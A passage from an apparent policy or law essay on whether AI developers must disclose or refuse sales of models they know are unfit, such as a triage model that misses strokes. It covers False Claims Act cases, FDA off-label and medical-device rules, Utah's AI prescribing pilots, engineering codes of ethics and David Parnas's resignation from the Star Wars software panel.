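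Cisco's 2019 settlement is closer to AI because the product was software. In 2008, a consultant at one of Cisco's distributors found that intruders could break into Cisco's video surveillance system, and he reported this to Cisco. He alleged that Cisco kept selling the system to government customers for years without fixing the flaw or telling them about it. Cisco paid federal and state governments $8.6 million, although nobody had shown that an intruder ever used the flaw. According to *Whistleblowers and the Expanding Reach of Cybersecurity Enforcement*, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025 over similar allegations, in a case started by one of its former directors.

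In *United States ex rel. Badr v. Triple Canopy*, a security company supplied about 330 guards for an air base in Iraq. The contract required them to pass a marksmanship test. The government alleged that many could not shoot well enough, that the company knew, and that someone put false scorecards in the guards' files. Triple Canopy's invoices listed only the number of guards. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the case to proceed. It decided that a bill for "guards" can be a half-truth when the supplier knows that they cannot do a guard's job. The court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it did not find that Triple Canopy had lied. NCBarBlog's *Triple Canopy and Evolving Standards of Materiality* discusses the decision as an application of *Escobar*. The company settled later in 2017 for $2.6 million.

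Established facts are rarer, because defendants who might owe triple damages have good reason to settle. But the defence contractor MORSE admitted some of the facts when it settled a cybersecurity case in 2025. It had told the Pentagon that its security score was 104, close to the maximum of 110, and then learned that the true score was −142. HaystackID's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* reports that the company took nearly a year to correct the record, and had received a federal subpoena by then. An AI developer would be in a very similar position if it advertised a miss rate to an agency, got a much worse result from a better test and kept sending invoices.

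In an older case, *United States v. Aerodex* (1972), an appeals court upheld the liability of a company that had delivered bearings for navy aircraft engines under a false part number. The company argued that its bearings were as good as the ones the navy had ordered, but this was not a defense. A developer that quietly substituted a cheaper model for the one in the contract might also be liable.

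### What it would cost

Suppose a developer sends a federal agency 20 invoices, totaling $10 million, for a model it knows is worthless for the agency's task, and the agency pays them. The agency has lost the full $10 million. In July 2025 the Justice Department set the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 per claim.

| | With the lowest penalties | With the highest penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the $10 million loss | $30,000,000 | $30,000,000 |
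| 20 penalties | $286,160 | $572,380 |
| Total | $30,286,160 | $30,572,380 |

The developer would normally also have to pay the relator's legal fees. A court can reduce the multiplier from three to two if the developer reports the facts within 30 days of learning them and cooperates fully, provided no case or investigation that it knows of has begun.

Nearly all of the total comes from the damages, so the parties would argue mostly about what the model was worth. If it was worth $6 million to the agency despite its faults, the loss is $4 million and the trebled damages are $12 million. Courts are wary of calling something worthless. In *United States ex rel. Absher v. Momence Meadows* (2014), an appeals court overturned a large verdict against a nursing home because evidence of poor care did not show that the care had no value. The developer of the ambulance model would point out that the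 model sorts most calls correctly. The government could answer that it was buying a model for an emergency line, where one that underrates strokes cannot be used.

Penalties matter more when claims are small and numerous. If clinics billed a federal health programme 10,000 times for the model's readings, the minimum penalties alone would total about $143 million, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines might limit them.

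A developer that sells to the government through another company may owe fewer penalties than the number of invoices that company submits. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor shipped falsely marked radio tubes to its customer in three batches, and the customer billed the government 35 times. The Supreme Court allowed only three penalties against the subcontractor, because it had committed only three acts that caused false claims.

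### Why disclosure usually defeats the claim

All of these cases depend on the government not knowing something. If the developer gives the agency its test results and the agency still buys the model, the developer has deceived nobody. Scienter will also be hard to prove, since a company that tells its customer about a defect does not appear to be trying to cheat.

Materiality also becomes harder to prove. *Escobar* treats the government's full payment of a claim as very strong evidence against materiality if the government actually knew when it paid that the supplier had broken a requirement. But many appeals courts weigh this evidence together with other factors, such as whether the requirement goes to the essence of the bargain, as K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) explains. If an agency kept paying for a faulty model for a month because it could not run its call centre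 without one, a court could reasonably accept that the fault was still material.

But continued payment can defeat even a very large claim, as it did in *United States ex rel. Harman v. Trinity Industries* (2017). Trinity made steel end units for highway guardrails, which are supposed to absorb the impact of a car. It changed the design without telling the Federal Highway Administration, and a competitor alleged that the new version was dangerous. A jury found against Trinity, and the judge ordered it to pay about $663 million. By then the agency had learned of the change and had confirmed that states could still use federal money to buy the units. The appeals court threw out the judgment, mainly for this reason. Its ruling left open whether the units were safe, which it did not have to decide.

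In *Triple Canopy*, by contrast, the government did not renew the company's contract, and it joined the relator's lawsuit. The Fourth Circuit took both as signs that marksmanship mattered to the government.

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning about accidents in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a military contractor can avoid liability for a defective design under state law if three conditions hold:

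- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the United States did not.

The Court added the last condition because the defence would otherwise give contractors a reason to keep quiet about dangers. They might lose the contract if they told the government, and would face no liability if they didn't.

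*Boyle* probably offers little protection to developers of general-purpose models. The government rarely specifies how a developer should design such a model, and the Court said the defence would not cover a stock helicopter that an official had ordered by model number. The defence might apply if the Pentagon had set detailed requirements for a model and reviewed the design, but not if the developer had withheld its worst test results.

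Disclosure has to be specific enough to inform the agency's decision, so a general notice about AI errors is not enough. A contract that allows "any lawful use" is not enough either, because the agency can't learn from permission to use a model for a task how often the model fails at it.

The information must also reach the agency that provides the money. If the ambulance service pays with a federal grant, its managers may know all about the strokes while the agency knows nothing, and what the managers know does not necessarily count as the federal government's knowledge. A developer that helped the managers describe the model as proven in a grant application could have caused a false claim, even though it had been completely honest with its own customer. The developer would be safer if it insisted that the application include the test results.

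The Act therefore punishes concealment, and a developer that is candid about supplying an unfit model has little to fear from it. This limits the Act's use as a source of a duty to refuse. If a developer tells a federal agency everything and the agency still buys a model that misses strokes, the Act does nothing for the people who suffer them. The Act does rule out selling the model and saying nothing, so a developer that would lose the sale by disclosing its test results must either disclose them or decline the sale.

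### Why AI cases would be difficult

The suppliers in the older cases had usually made promises that anyone could check, for example by dropping a flare ten feet to see whether it ignited. A contract for AI may promise only "accurate triage support", which is hard to prove false. Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, discuss the misstatement of a model's accuracy as a possible false claim, and recognise that honest error and fraud are difficult to separate in AI cases. They report that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion in a single year, so many such vague promises may already be in force.

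Even a number can be ambiguous. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled a case under the state's consumer protection law with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied. A company can get a low rate without stating a false number by choosing a narrow definition of "severe". Pieces paid no penalty, but it had to agree to explain what its accuracy figures meant and how it calculated them.

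Everyone also expects a model to make some errors, so a missed emergency does not prove that the developer broke a promise. Suppose the developer promised the agency a miss rate below 0.2%, based only on the test with two misses in 1,500 calls. That test could not rule out a rate twice as high. Whether the promise was knowingly false would depend on what the developer believed the test had shown. If an employee had written that the sample was too small to support the promise, and a manager sent it to the agency anyway, the government could argue that this was reckless. Without such a note, the promise would look like an ordinary statistical mistake. Akin Gump's *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court's Decision in Escobar* (2016) quotes the Court's warning that the Act is not for punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract".

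A statement about a model's miss rate may be true when the developer signs the contract and false six months later, after an update. If the developer knows this and keeps billing for "triage that meets the agreed limit", each new invoice may be false, although the earlier ones were not. An update that brings the miss rate back within the limit could make later invoices true, unless the developer won the contract by fraud.

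A developer may also be tempted to reuse a good result from another version of its model, but a miss rate measured on one version could mislead an agency that is using another. The government brought a case against Georgia Tech over a similar claim. Mondaq's *DOJ Cyber Fraud Settlements Show the Expanding Reach* reports allegations that the university gave the Pentagon a security score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, and that the score did not apply to any system that handled the Pentagon's information. The university settled without admitting liability.

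An agency can avoid many of these problems by writing a contract that sets a maximum miss rate, defines which calls count as misses, and requires the developer to report any later test that gives a worse result. A developer that signs it can easily tell when it would be lying.

As of December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether an AI developer violated the Act by selling a model that it knew was unfit. Two disputes are fairly similar, though the reports on them do not describe False Claims Act cases. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* reports that Rhombus Power told officials that its software had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance. It also reports that, according to former employees, officials and military assessments, the company's products often fell short of its claims. A former vice president sued the company in 2026,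 accusing it among other things of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do. Rhombus says that an outside law firm found nothing to support his allegations. Claims Journal (2026) reports that an employee of Shield AI, which makes autonomous military aircraft, also sued his employer, alleging that it did not properly address his warnings about safety and fraud.

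The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has filed one. Relators have to file in secret so that the government can investigate, and the secrecy can last for years. The suit against Cisco began in 2011 and became public in 2019.

### Whether whistleblowers can keep suing

A government customer can seldom discover on its own that an internal evaluation contradicts a sales claim, so enforcement against AI developers would probably depend on employees. Whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 suits in fiscal year 2025, according to K&L Gates. Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* reports that whistleblower suits brought in $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion the government recovered that year.

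Relators' right to bring qui tam suits is under challenge. In 2023 three Supreme Court justices said there were substantial arguments that these suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that they do and dismissed the *Zafirov* case, reasoning that relators exercise the power of federal officers without being properly appointed.

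Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that an appeals court reversed her ruling on 1 September 2026. The court held that relators are not officers, because each works on a single case and holds no continuing position. It sent the case back for the judge to consider two other arguments. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), these rest on the clauses that vest executive power in the president and require him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. They are arguably more serious for relators, since they concern who controls the government's lawsuits rather than whether the person who brings them is an officer. Appeals in two other circuits raise the same issues, though the judges in one have sent the parties to mediation. The Supreme Court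 declined to take up the question in May 2026.

The Justice Department has also encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits against companies, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). If the courts ended qui tam suits, the department could still sue a developer itself. But an engineer who had seen the missed strokes could no longer receive a share of the recovery, and so would have less reason to risk their job by reporting them.

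## Medical uses: what off-label law asks of a maker

If the law treats the ambulance service's model as a medical device, the developer may need a regulator's permission before selling it at all. Medical law is also useful more generally. Doctors regularly use drugs and devices for purposes that no regulator has approved, and the makers usually know about it, so courts and regulators have had decades to work out what to require of makers who know.

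### How the law divides the decision

A company that wants to sell a new device in the United States tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the device is for, and the FDA judges whether it is safe and effective enough for that intended use. Many moderate-risk devices need only clearance, which a company gets by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

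Doctors may then prescribe for uses the label doesn't cover. Lachman Consultants' *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) quotes the FDA's explanation that they do so when they judge an unapproved use suits a particular patient, whose needs may differ from those of the people the approval covers. The maker may not promote unapproved uses. If it could, a company with approval for one use could advertise others and would have little reason to test them.

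### When the maker only knows

For decades, under the FDA's regulation on the intended uses of devices, 21 CFR 801.4, knowledge alone seemed to create a duty. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the old wording, which covered a manufacturer that knew, or had notice, that buyers would use its device for purposes "other than the ones for which he offers it". The manufacturer then had to provide adequate labelling for those purposes, but it could not lawfully add an unapproved use to the label without the FDA's permission. Read literally, the clause meant that a maker who learned of an off-label use had to get permission for it or stop selling the device, which is very close to a duty to refuse.

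The FDA rarely enforced this clause, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*, and proposed deleting it in 2015. The agency issued a different version in January 2017, but industry groups petitioned against it and it never took effect. A 2021 rule finally replaced the clause. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved use of an approved or cleared device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way.

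Some commenters on the proposed rule objected to the word "solely" because it implies that a firm's knowledge still counts when there is other evidence. One pointed out that a firm does not control what doctors do, and another wanted the agency to consider only promotional conduct. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2021) that sellers could then hide their purpose by leaving it off the label. It gave the example of a man who imported the active ingredient of some cough medicines and sold it as a recreational drug. Five customers died in four months, and he kept selling after he learned of the first two deaths.

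That is a good reason not to trust labels alone, but the man has little in common with a company that makes a cleared device for which surgeons have found another use. The FDA's position still leaves such a company unsure how much it can safely do once it knows about that use. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) advised firms to recheck activities they had assumed were safe.

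The FDA was clearer about warnings. If a company sends doctors specific safety information to protect patients who receive a drug off-label, the agency does not treat this as evidence that the company intends that use. Otherwise, warning people would increase a maker's legal risk. The FDA can also require a warning on a drug's label about a common off-label use that carries a significant risk. So when a maker knows that doctors use its product dangerously, it is usually expected under medical law to give a warning rather than refuse to sell.

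Congress has made at least one exception, for human growth hormone. It is a crime to knowingly distribute the hormone for human use unless it is to treat a disease or other recognised condition, the government has authorised that use, and a doctor has ordered it. A supplier who knows that a customer wants it for bodybuilding must therefore refuse the sale. The Federal Register notice mentions this law and notes that Congress or the FDA could write similar rules for other products.

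Knowledge without promotion was also not enough for liability in *Warner-Lambert v. Apotex* (2003), a patent case. Apotex wanted to sell a generic version of gabapentin for epilepsy, an approved use. Warner-Lambert had a patent on using the drug for neurodegenerative diseases, a use the FDA had not approved, and argued that Apotex knew some doctors would prescribe its version for those diseases. A federal appeals court held that knowing about the doctors' infringement did not make Apotex liable, since Apotex had done nothing to encourage it. The court's reasoning is close to the FDA's, though the case was not about who should pay when a patient is hurt. A year later, Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty over its promotion of gabapentin for unapproved uses and agreed to pay $430 million.

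### Norian XR

Norian XR was a bone cement the FDA cleared in 2002 for filling gaps in bone. Its label warned surgeons against using it for compression fractures of the spine, which are common in older people with weak bones. Norian and its parent company, Synthes, wanted to sell it for those fractures. According to the indictment, summarised in Medical Xpress (2010), the company's own pilot studies had shown that the cement could cause blood clots in humans. Research on pigs suggested that such clots could move to the lungs.

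The companies did not ask the FDA for permission to run a trial. Outpatient Surgery Magazine's *Synthes Admits Guilt in Illegal Off-Label Bone Cement Testing* reports that they organised "test market" operations by selected surgeons, and that three patients died. MassDevice notes that nobody established that the cement caused the deaths, but none of the surgeons could rule it out.

Both companies pleaded guilty in 2010, Norian to a felony and 110 misdemeanours. Synthes paid $24.3 million and had to sell Norian, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fourth ex-Synthes executive sentenced in illegal use of bone cements* (2011). Four executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour and went to prison. The two most senior received nine months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

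The executives' guilty pleas are the most worrying part of the case for managers elsewhere. Gould (2011), a lawyer who wrote about the first three to be sentenced, stresses that the government did not prove any of them intended to commit a crime. They pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, under a doctrine that lets courts convict senior managers of an offence they had the power to prevent, even if they did not know about it.

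The companies themselves chose the forbidden use, recruited the surgeons and studied the results. An AI developer would be acting similarly if its usage policy prohibited emergency triage while its engineers helped an ambulance service set up the model for triage. This might not be a crime, but the developer could hardly describe the use as the customer's own idea.

### What a maker may tell doctors

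A ban on promotion could also keep useful information from doctors. In January 2025 the FDA issued guidance on what companies may send them about unapproved uses of approved or cleared products. It covers journal reprints, clinical guidelines, reference texts and digital resources for clinicians, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). Under the guidance, the material should be scientifically sound. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use, disclose the limits of the evidence and keep the material separate from its advertising.

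A company that follows these recommendations gets some protection. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* (2025) quotes the FDA as not intending to treat the communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use". But this describes how the FDA intends to enforce the law and does not change the law itself, and it was not yet in effect when the FDA published it, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products* (2025) notes.

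The guidance would be a good example for an AI developer that wants to share test results without using them as a sales pitch. The developer could give the ambulance service's medical director the full results, including the missed strokes, and state plainly that nobody has shown the model to be safe for triage. Its sales staff should not summarise those results as "99% accurate".

### When a maker must withhold its product

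Since 2007 the FDA has had the power to require more than a warning for some drugs, through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy. The strictest of these programmes allow a maker to supply the drug only through certified prescribers, pharmacies or clinics.

Zyprexa Relprevv is a long-acting injection of olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia. In trials, fewer than 1 in 1,000 injections left the patient heavily sedated or delirious, sometimes hours later, and doctors could not predict which injection would do it. The FDA approved the drug in 2009, on condition that the maker, Eli Lilly, ran this programme:

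1. Prescribers, pharmacies and clinics complete training and enrol with Lilly. Each clinic must have ready access to emergency services.
2. The prescriber explains the risk to the patient and enrols them in a registry.
3. The pharmacy checks these enrolments before it supplies the drug, and sends it only to an enrolled clinic, never to the patient.
4. After every injection, clinic staff watch the patient for at least three hours. Someone then accompanies the patient home.
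5. If a patient becomes sedated or delirious, staff report it to Lilly.

The drug's failure rate is close to the 0.2% that the ambulance service might accept from its model, and in both cases nobody knows in advance which patient will be harmed. The FDA could accept the injection's risk because someone would be watching the patient when it went wrong. If a clinic cannot spare a nurse for three hours, Lilly must refuse to supply the drug, however well the clinic's managers understand the danger. An ambulance service that sends low-rated calls to the nurse line with no second check is like a clinic that lets patients drive home straight after the injection.

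The FDA can also restrict who may buy a device. In 2018 it limited sales of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, to providers who agreed to review a checklist of risks with each patient and give the patient a chance to sign it. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year, citing falling sales.

In all these cases the maker carries out the regulator's decision. The regulator can see evidence from several companies, and has to consider patients who would go without treatment. In 2025 the FDA ended a restricted programme for clozapine, another drug for schizophrenia, after deciding that the programme was no longer necessary and that it made the drug harder to get. A single company might never have made that decision, since it would be blamed for any later deaths and get little credit for better access.

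A company's reasons for withholding a product are also open to suspicion. Generic drug makers accused Celgene of using the safety programme for thalidomide as an excuse to deny them the samples they needed to develop cheaper versions. In response to such complaints, Congress passed a law in 2019 that lets generic makers sue for samples. An AI developer that refuses to supply a competitor on safety grounds can expect similar suspicion, especially if it sells its own product for the same job.

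Makers sometimes withhold drugs without being ordered to, as several did when American prisons wanted them for executions. But no agency runs a programme like Lilly's for general-purpose AI models, so a developer that wants one has to write the conditions itself and persuade customers to accept them.

### When a chatbot becomes a device

Software is a medical device in American law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless an exemption applies. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside this definition because its developer offers it for almost anything. A developer that advertises the same model for detecting strokes is probably selling a device. A software company could also turn the model into a device by building a triage product on it, and that company, rather than the developer, would usually need the FDA's permission.

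The main exemption is for software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals rather than patients, and must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in one respect. It no longer plans to enforce the device rules against software merely for giving a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

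The ambulance model would probably not qualify for the exemption. A dispatcher has perhaps a minute per call, too little time to review why the model rated the call as minor, and the FDA treats urgent decisions as a poor fit for the exemption for this reason. Many dispatchers are also not health professionals in the ordinary sense.

Developers try to stay outside the definition partly by how they describe their products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was intended to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic announced its own health features the same month and said that Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and refer people to health professionals for personal guidance. These are sensible limits, but American courts do not have to accept a seller's description. The Federal Register notice lists convictions of people who sold drugs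 labelled "not for human consumption" or "for research only".

Those sellers were plainly lying about their products, and developers of health chatbots are not. But under the regulation, a product's design and the circumstances of its sale count as evidence of intent. A feature that imports a user's blood tests and explains which results are worrying is harder to describe as providing general information than a chatbot that answers occasional questions about headaches.

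A technical restriction may help a developer more than a disclaimer. The FDA says its review of software may leave out a function that the company has locked and not submitted. The company must get any permission it needs before unlocking that function. A developer could similarly block emergency triage in its health product until it had evidence that the model could do it.

British law depends more on what the manufacturer claims. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if it was developed for general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims for it, but probably is one if the developer adapts or directs it towards medical purposes.

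### Permission in stages: the Utah pilot

Utah offers a middle course between banning a medical use of AI and allowing it outright. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for one year so that Nolla Health can let an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the consent of the agency that regulates the field to do this.

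ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's limits. The system treats only adults and can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, not pills. It does not handle severe acne, and it must choose from treatment plans that the company fixed in advance. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards, every day. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample.

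The early stages are too small to detect rare errors. If doctors found no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, and 500 patients without one would only lower that limit to 0.6%. That evidence is probably enough for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation or delay and a doctor could correct them, but it would be far too weak for emergency calls. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, but clinicians can agree with a recommendation that is wrong.

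In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The pilot began with 192 drugs, and doctors were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Slides from the State of Utah report that the system was generally overcautious, and that reviewers agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other. The pilot has since dropped one drug. A developer can learn this sort of thing only by allowing limited use, so refusing outright has a real drawback.

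Nolla's agreement also bars the company from using its terms with patients to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the system's outputs. Developers' standard contracts, by contrast, contain "as is" clauses. If an ambulance service could get the same promise for its callers, the developer would have a much stronger reason to restrict the model or decline the sale.

Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The state's agreement leaves federal law in force and states that it is not an endorsement, so Nolla cannot rely on Utah's consent to settle either question.

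### Models without a label

Off-label law is written for products that have a label. Before a surgeon could misuse Norian XR, the FDA had cleared it for another use and the company had written down which uses it was not meant for. Most AI models have no approved medical use, so a hospital has nothing to show it when it is using a model in an untested way.

The 2021 rule protects a company that merely knows of an unapproved use, but only if its product is already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use, so a developer whose model has never had that status cannot rely on it. If the developer knows that hospitals use its chatbot for diagnosis, the FDA could treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. Doing so on knowledge alone would be a bold step, because every large developer knows in general that people ask chatbots about their symptoms. Knowing that a particular ambulance service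 will use the model to sort emergency calls is much more specific.

The usual reasons for leaving the decision to the buyer are weaker too. Unlike a doctor who prescribes off-label, the ambulance service's managers would not weigh the risks for each patient. A drug maker cannot get a vial back after selling it, but the developer of a hosted model can restrict or end a customer's access at any time.

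A developer could fill part of the gap by writing its own label. The label would list the tasks the developer had tested, with error rates and test conditions, and the tasks the model had failed. Customers could still use the model off-label, but they would know they were doing so and could run their own tests first. Emergency triage would be on the list of failures, and the developer's sales staff could not recommend the model to an ambulance service without contradicting the label.

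## What ethics adds to the legal duties

Suppose the developer lists emergency triage among the tasks its model has failed and shows the ambulance service the strokes the model missed, but the service still wants to buy it. In most of the United States, the developer could then sell the model with little fear of a legal claim from the service. Whether it should is a moral question. Engineers have faced such questions for much longer than AI companies have, and their professional codes are a good place to start looking for answers.

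### What professional codes require

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to put public safety first and to take on work only if education or experience has qualified them for it. They must tell clients "when they believe a project will not be successful". If a client overrules an engineer in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If the ambulance service's managers went ahead despite a warning, an AI engineer who followed this rule would also have to tell someone like the state's regulator of emergency services.

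The code also forbids engineers to complete or sign plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If the client insists, they must notify the authorities and "withdraw from further service on the project". This duty to refuse works well for bridges, because published standards specify the loads a bridge must carry. But no agreed standard specifies how many emergencies a triage model may miss, so an AI engineer could rarely show that a sale violated a standard.

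Under the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery adopted in 2018, which is its current one, members should disclose a system's limitations to the appropriate parties. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it frequently "or it should not be deployed". The ambulance model seems to be such a system, since its developer doesn't know why it underrates strokes. Reassessment would require records of what happened to callers, so a service that keeps none should not get the model. According to the code's passage on security, "the best option may be to not implement the system" where harm is predictable or unavoidable.

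Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) interprets the code more strongly, as urging companies not to market some products whose ill effects they cannot reduce. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the drafting, told Xconomy that computing professionals should not facilitate things that are bad for society. Few people would disagree with that principle, but it is hard to apply to a model that catches most emergencies and misses some strokes.

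A separate code for software engineers is more useful here. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, quotes its rule that engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe". After two misses in 1,500 test calls, the developer could not tell whether its model met the service's limit. An engineer in that position lacks that belief and should withhold approval until someone has tested more calls.

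All these codes apply to people rather than companies. NSPE requires engineers to follow its code whatever kind of business employs them, so an engineer cannot use company policy as an excuse for breaking it. An ACM member who breaks the ACM's code may lose their membership but can go on writing software.

### Whether AI developers are a profession

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to make AI engineering a profession like medicine (Sharma 2025). Anyone who builds commercial AI would need training and proof of competence to get a licence. Engineers would write binding technical and ethical standards, and tribunals of their peers would investigate malpractice. Sharma argues that engineers could then refuse a company's orders if following them risked malpractice. A witness mentioned the proposal at a Senate hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor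 Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. The surgeon Dana Suskind made a more modest proposal in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* (2025). An oath without a licence would probably change much less, because an engineer who broke it could keep working.

Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, has considered holding software engineers to a professional standard in malpractice suits. Sharma reports that he doubts this would suit AI engineers, because their field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, since its institutions would produce the standards. She may be right in the long run, but a tribunal could hardly judge the ambulance model before those standards exist. The limit on missed emergencies also depends as much on emergency medicine as on engineering.

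It would also be hard to decide whose licence was at stake. Hundreds of people may work on a general-purpose model before any ambulance service asks about it. NSPE's code deals with a similar problem by allowing one engineer to take responsibility for a whole project, as long as qualified engineers sign each technical part. An AI company could adopt this practice now by requiring a named engineer to approve each high-stakes use.

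Professions have special duties largely because customers cannot easily judge expert work and the public suffers when it is bad. Both are true of AI, so developers have much the same moral reasons for candour and restraint, even though they are unlicensed and not yet a profession in the way that doctors are.

### David Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for Navy aircraft, joined a Pentagon panel on the software. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day, but he resigned on 28 June, after its first meeting, and submitted eight short essays with his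 letter.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. If the load on a bridge rises slightly, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can calculate how it will behave under loads they have not tested. But a slightly different input can make a program do something entirely different, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers therefore have to keep fixing errors after the software is in use. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to do this, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

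None of this would be possible with a missile shield. Its programmers could not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, because the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system in realistic conditions, and the war might last only half an hour, leaving no time for repairs. Engineers could build systems that survive the failure of some parts, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where the failures were predictable and independent, and an attacker would try to cause many at once. He concluded that even if someone built a shield that worked, nobody would have good reason to trust it.

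Parnas also objected to how his colleagues justified taking the money. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, quotes his view that scientists had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had "no technological magic". Parnas wrote that the programme was a "pot of gold" for many researchers. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) describes scientists who told him the programme was good for their laboratories, though they knew that the shield Reagan had promised wasn't real. Old friends suggested that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. According to the interview's introduction, he felt that the programme misled the public and did not want to participate in "that fraud". Parnas (1988) titled a chapter *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*.

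Commander James Offutt, the official who received Parnas's letter, conceded that current programming methods would probably not be reliable. But he told the New York Times that this was a research programme, that Parnas and the others had been there to look for better methods, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reports criticism that Parnas had acted too hastily. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), from the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, denied that computer science had established any inherent limit of the kind Parnas described.

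The panel continued without Parnas. By then called the Eastport Study Group (1986), it concluded that the computers and software for a missile defence were within reach. Charles Seitz, a member who stayed, argued for this view in a debate with Parnas at MIT in 1985. According to Bowyer, Seitz thought that everything depended on the system's architecture, and that a system organised as a hierarchy of modules would be easier to build and test. Danny Cohen, the panel's chair, was on Seitz's side in the debate, and Cohen and Parnas (1987) later published their opposing views together.

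Bowyer thinks that Parnas had the better technical argument, because Seitz explained how to build the system but not how to test whether it would work in a war. That seems right, but Offutt also had a point. A researcher can honestly take money to work on a problem that may be impossible, as long as the sponsor knows the odds, but not to build a shield that the researcher privately believes will never work. Parnas's complaint about his colleagues is therefore mostly about honesty, and it does not apply to Seitz, who believed what he told the Pentagon.

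Bowyer also points out that an unreliable missile shield might still have been worth funding. Some of Reagan's defenders say the programme helped bring down the Soviet Union, which tried to respond to it. An ambulance service is unlikely to have a similar reason to buy a model that misses strokes.

### Asking first whether a system works

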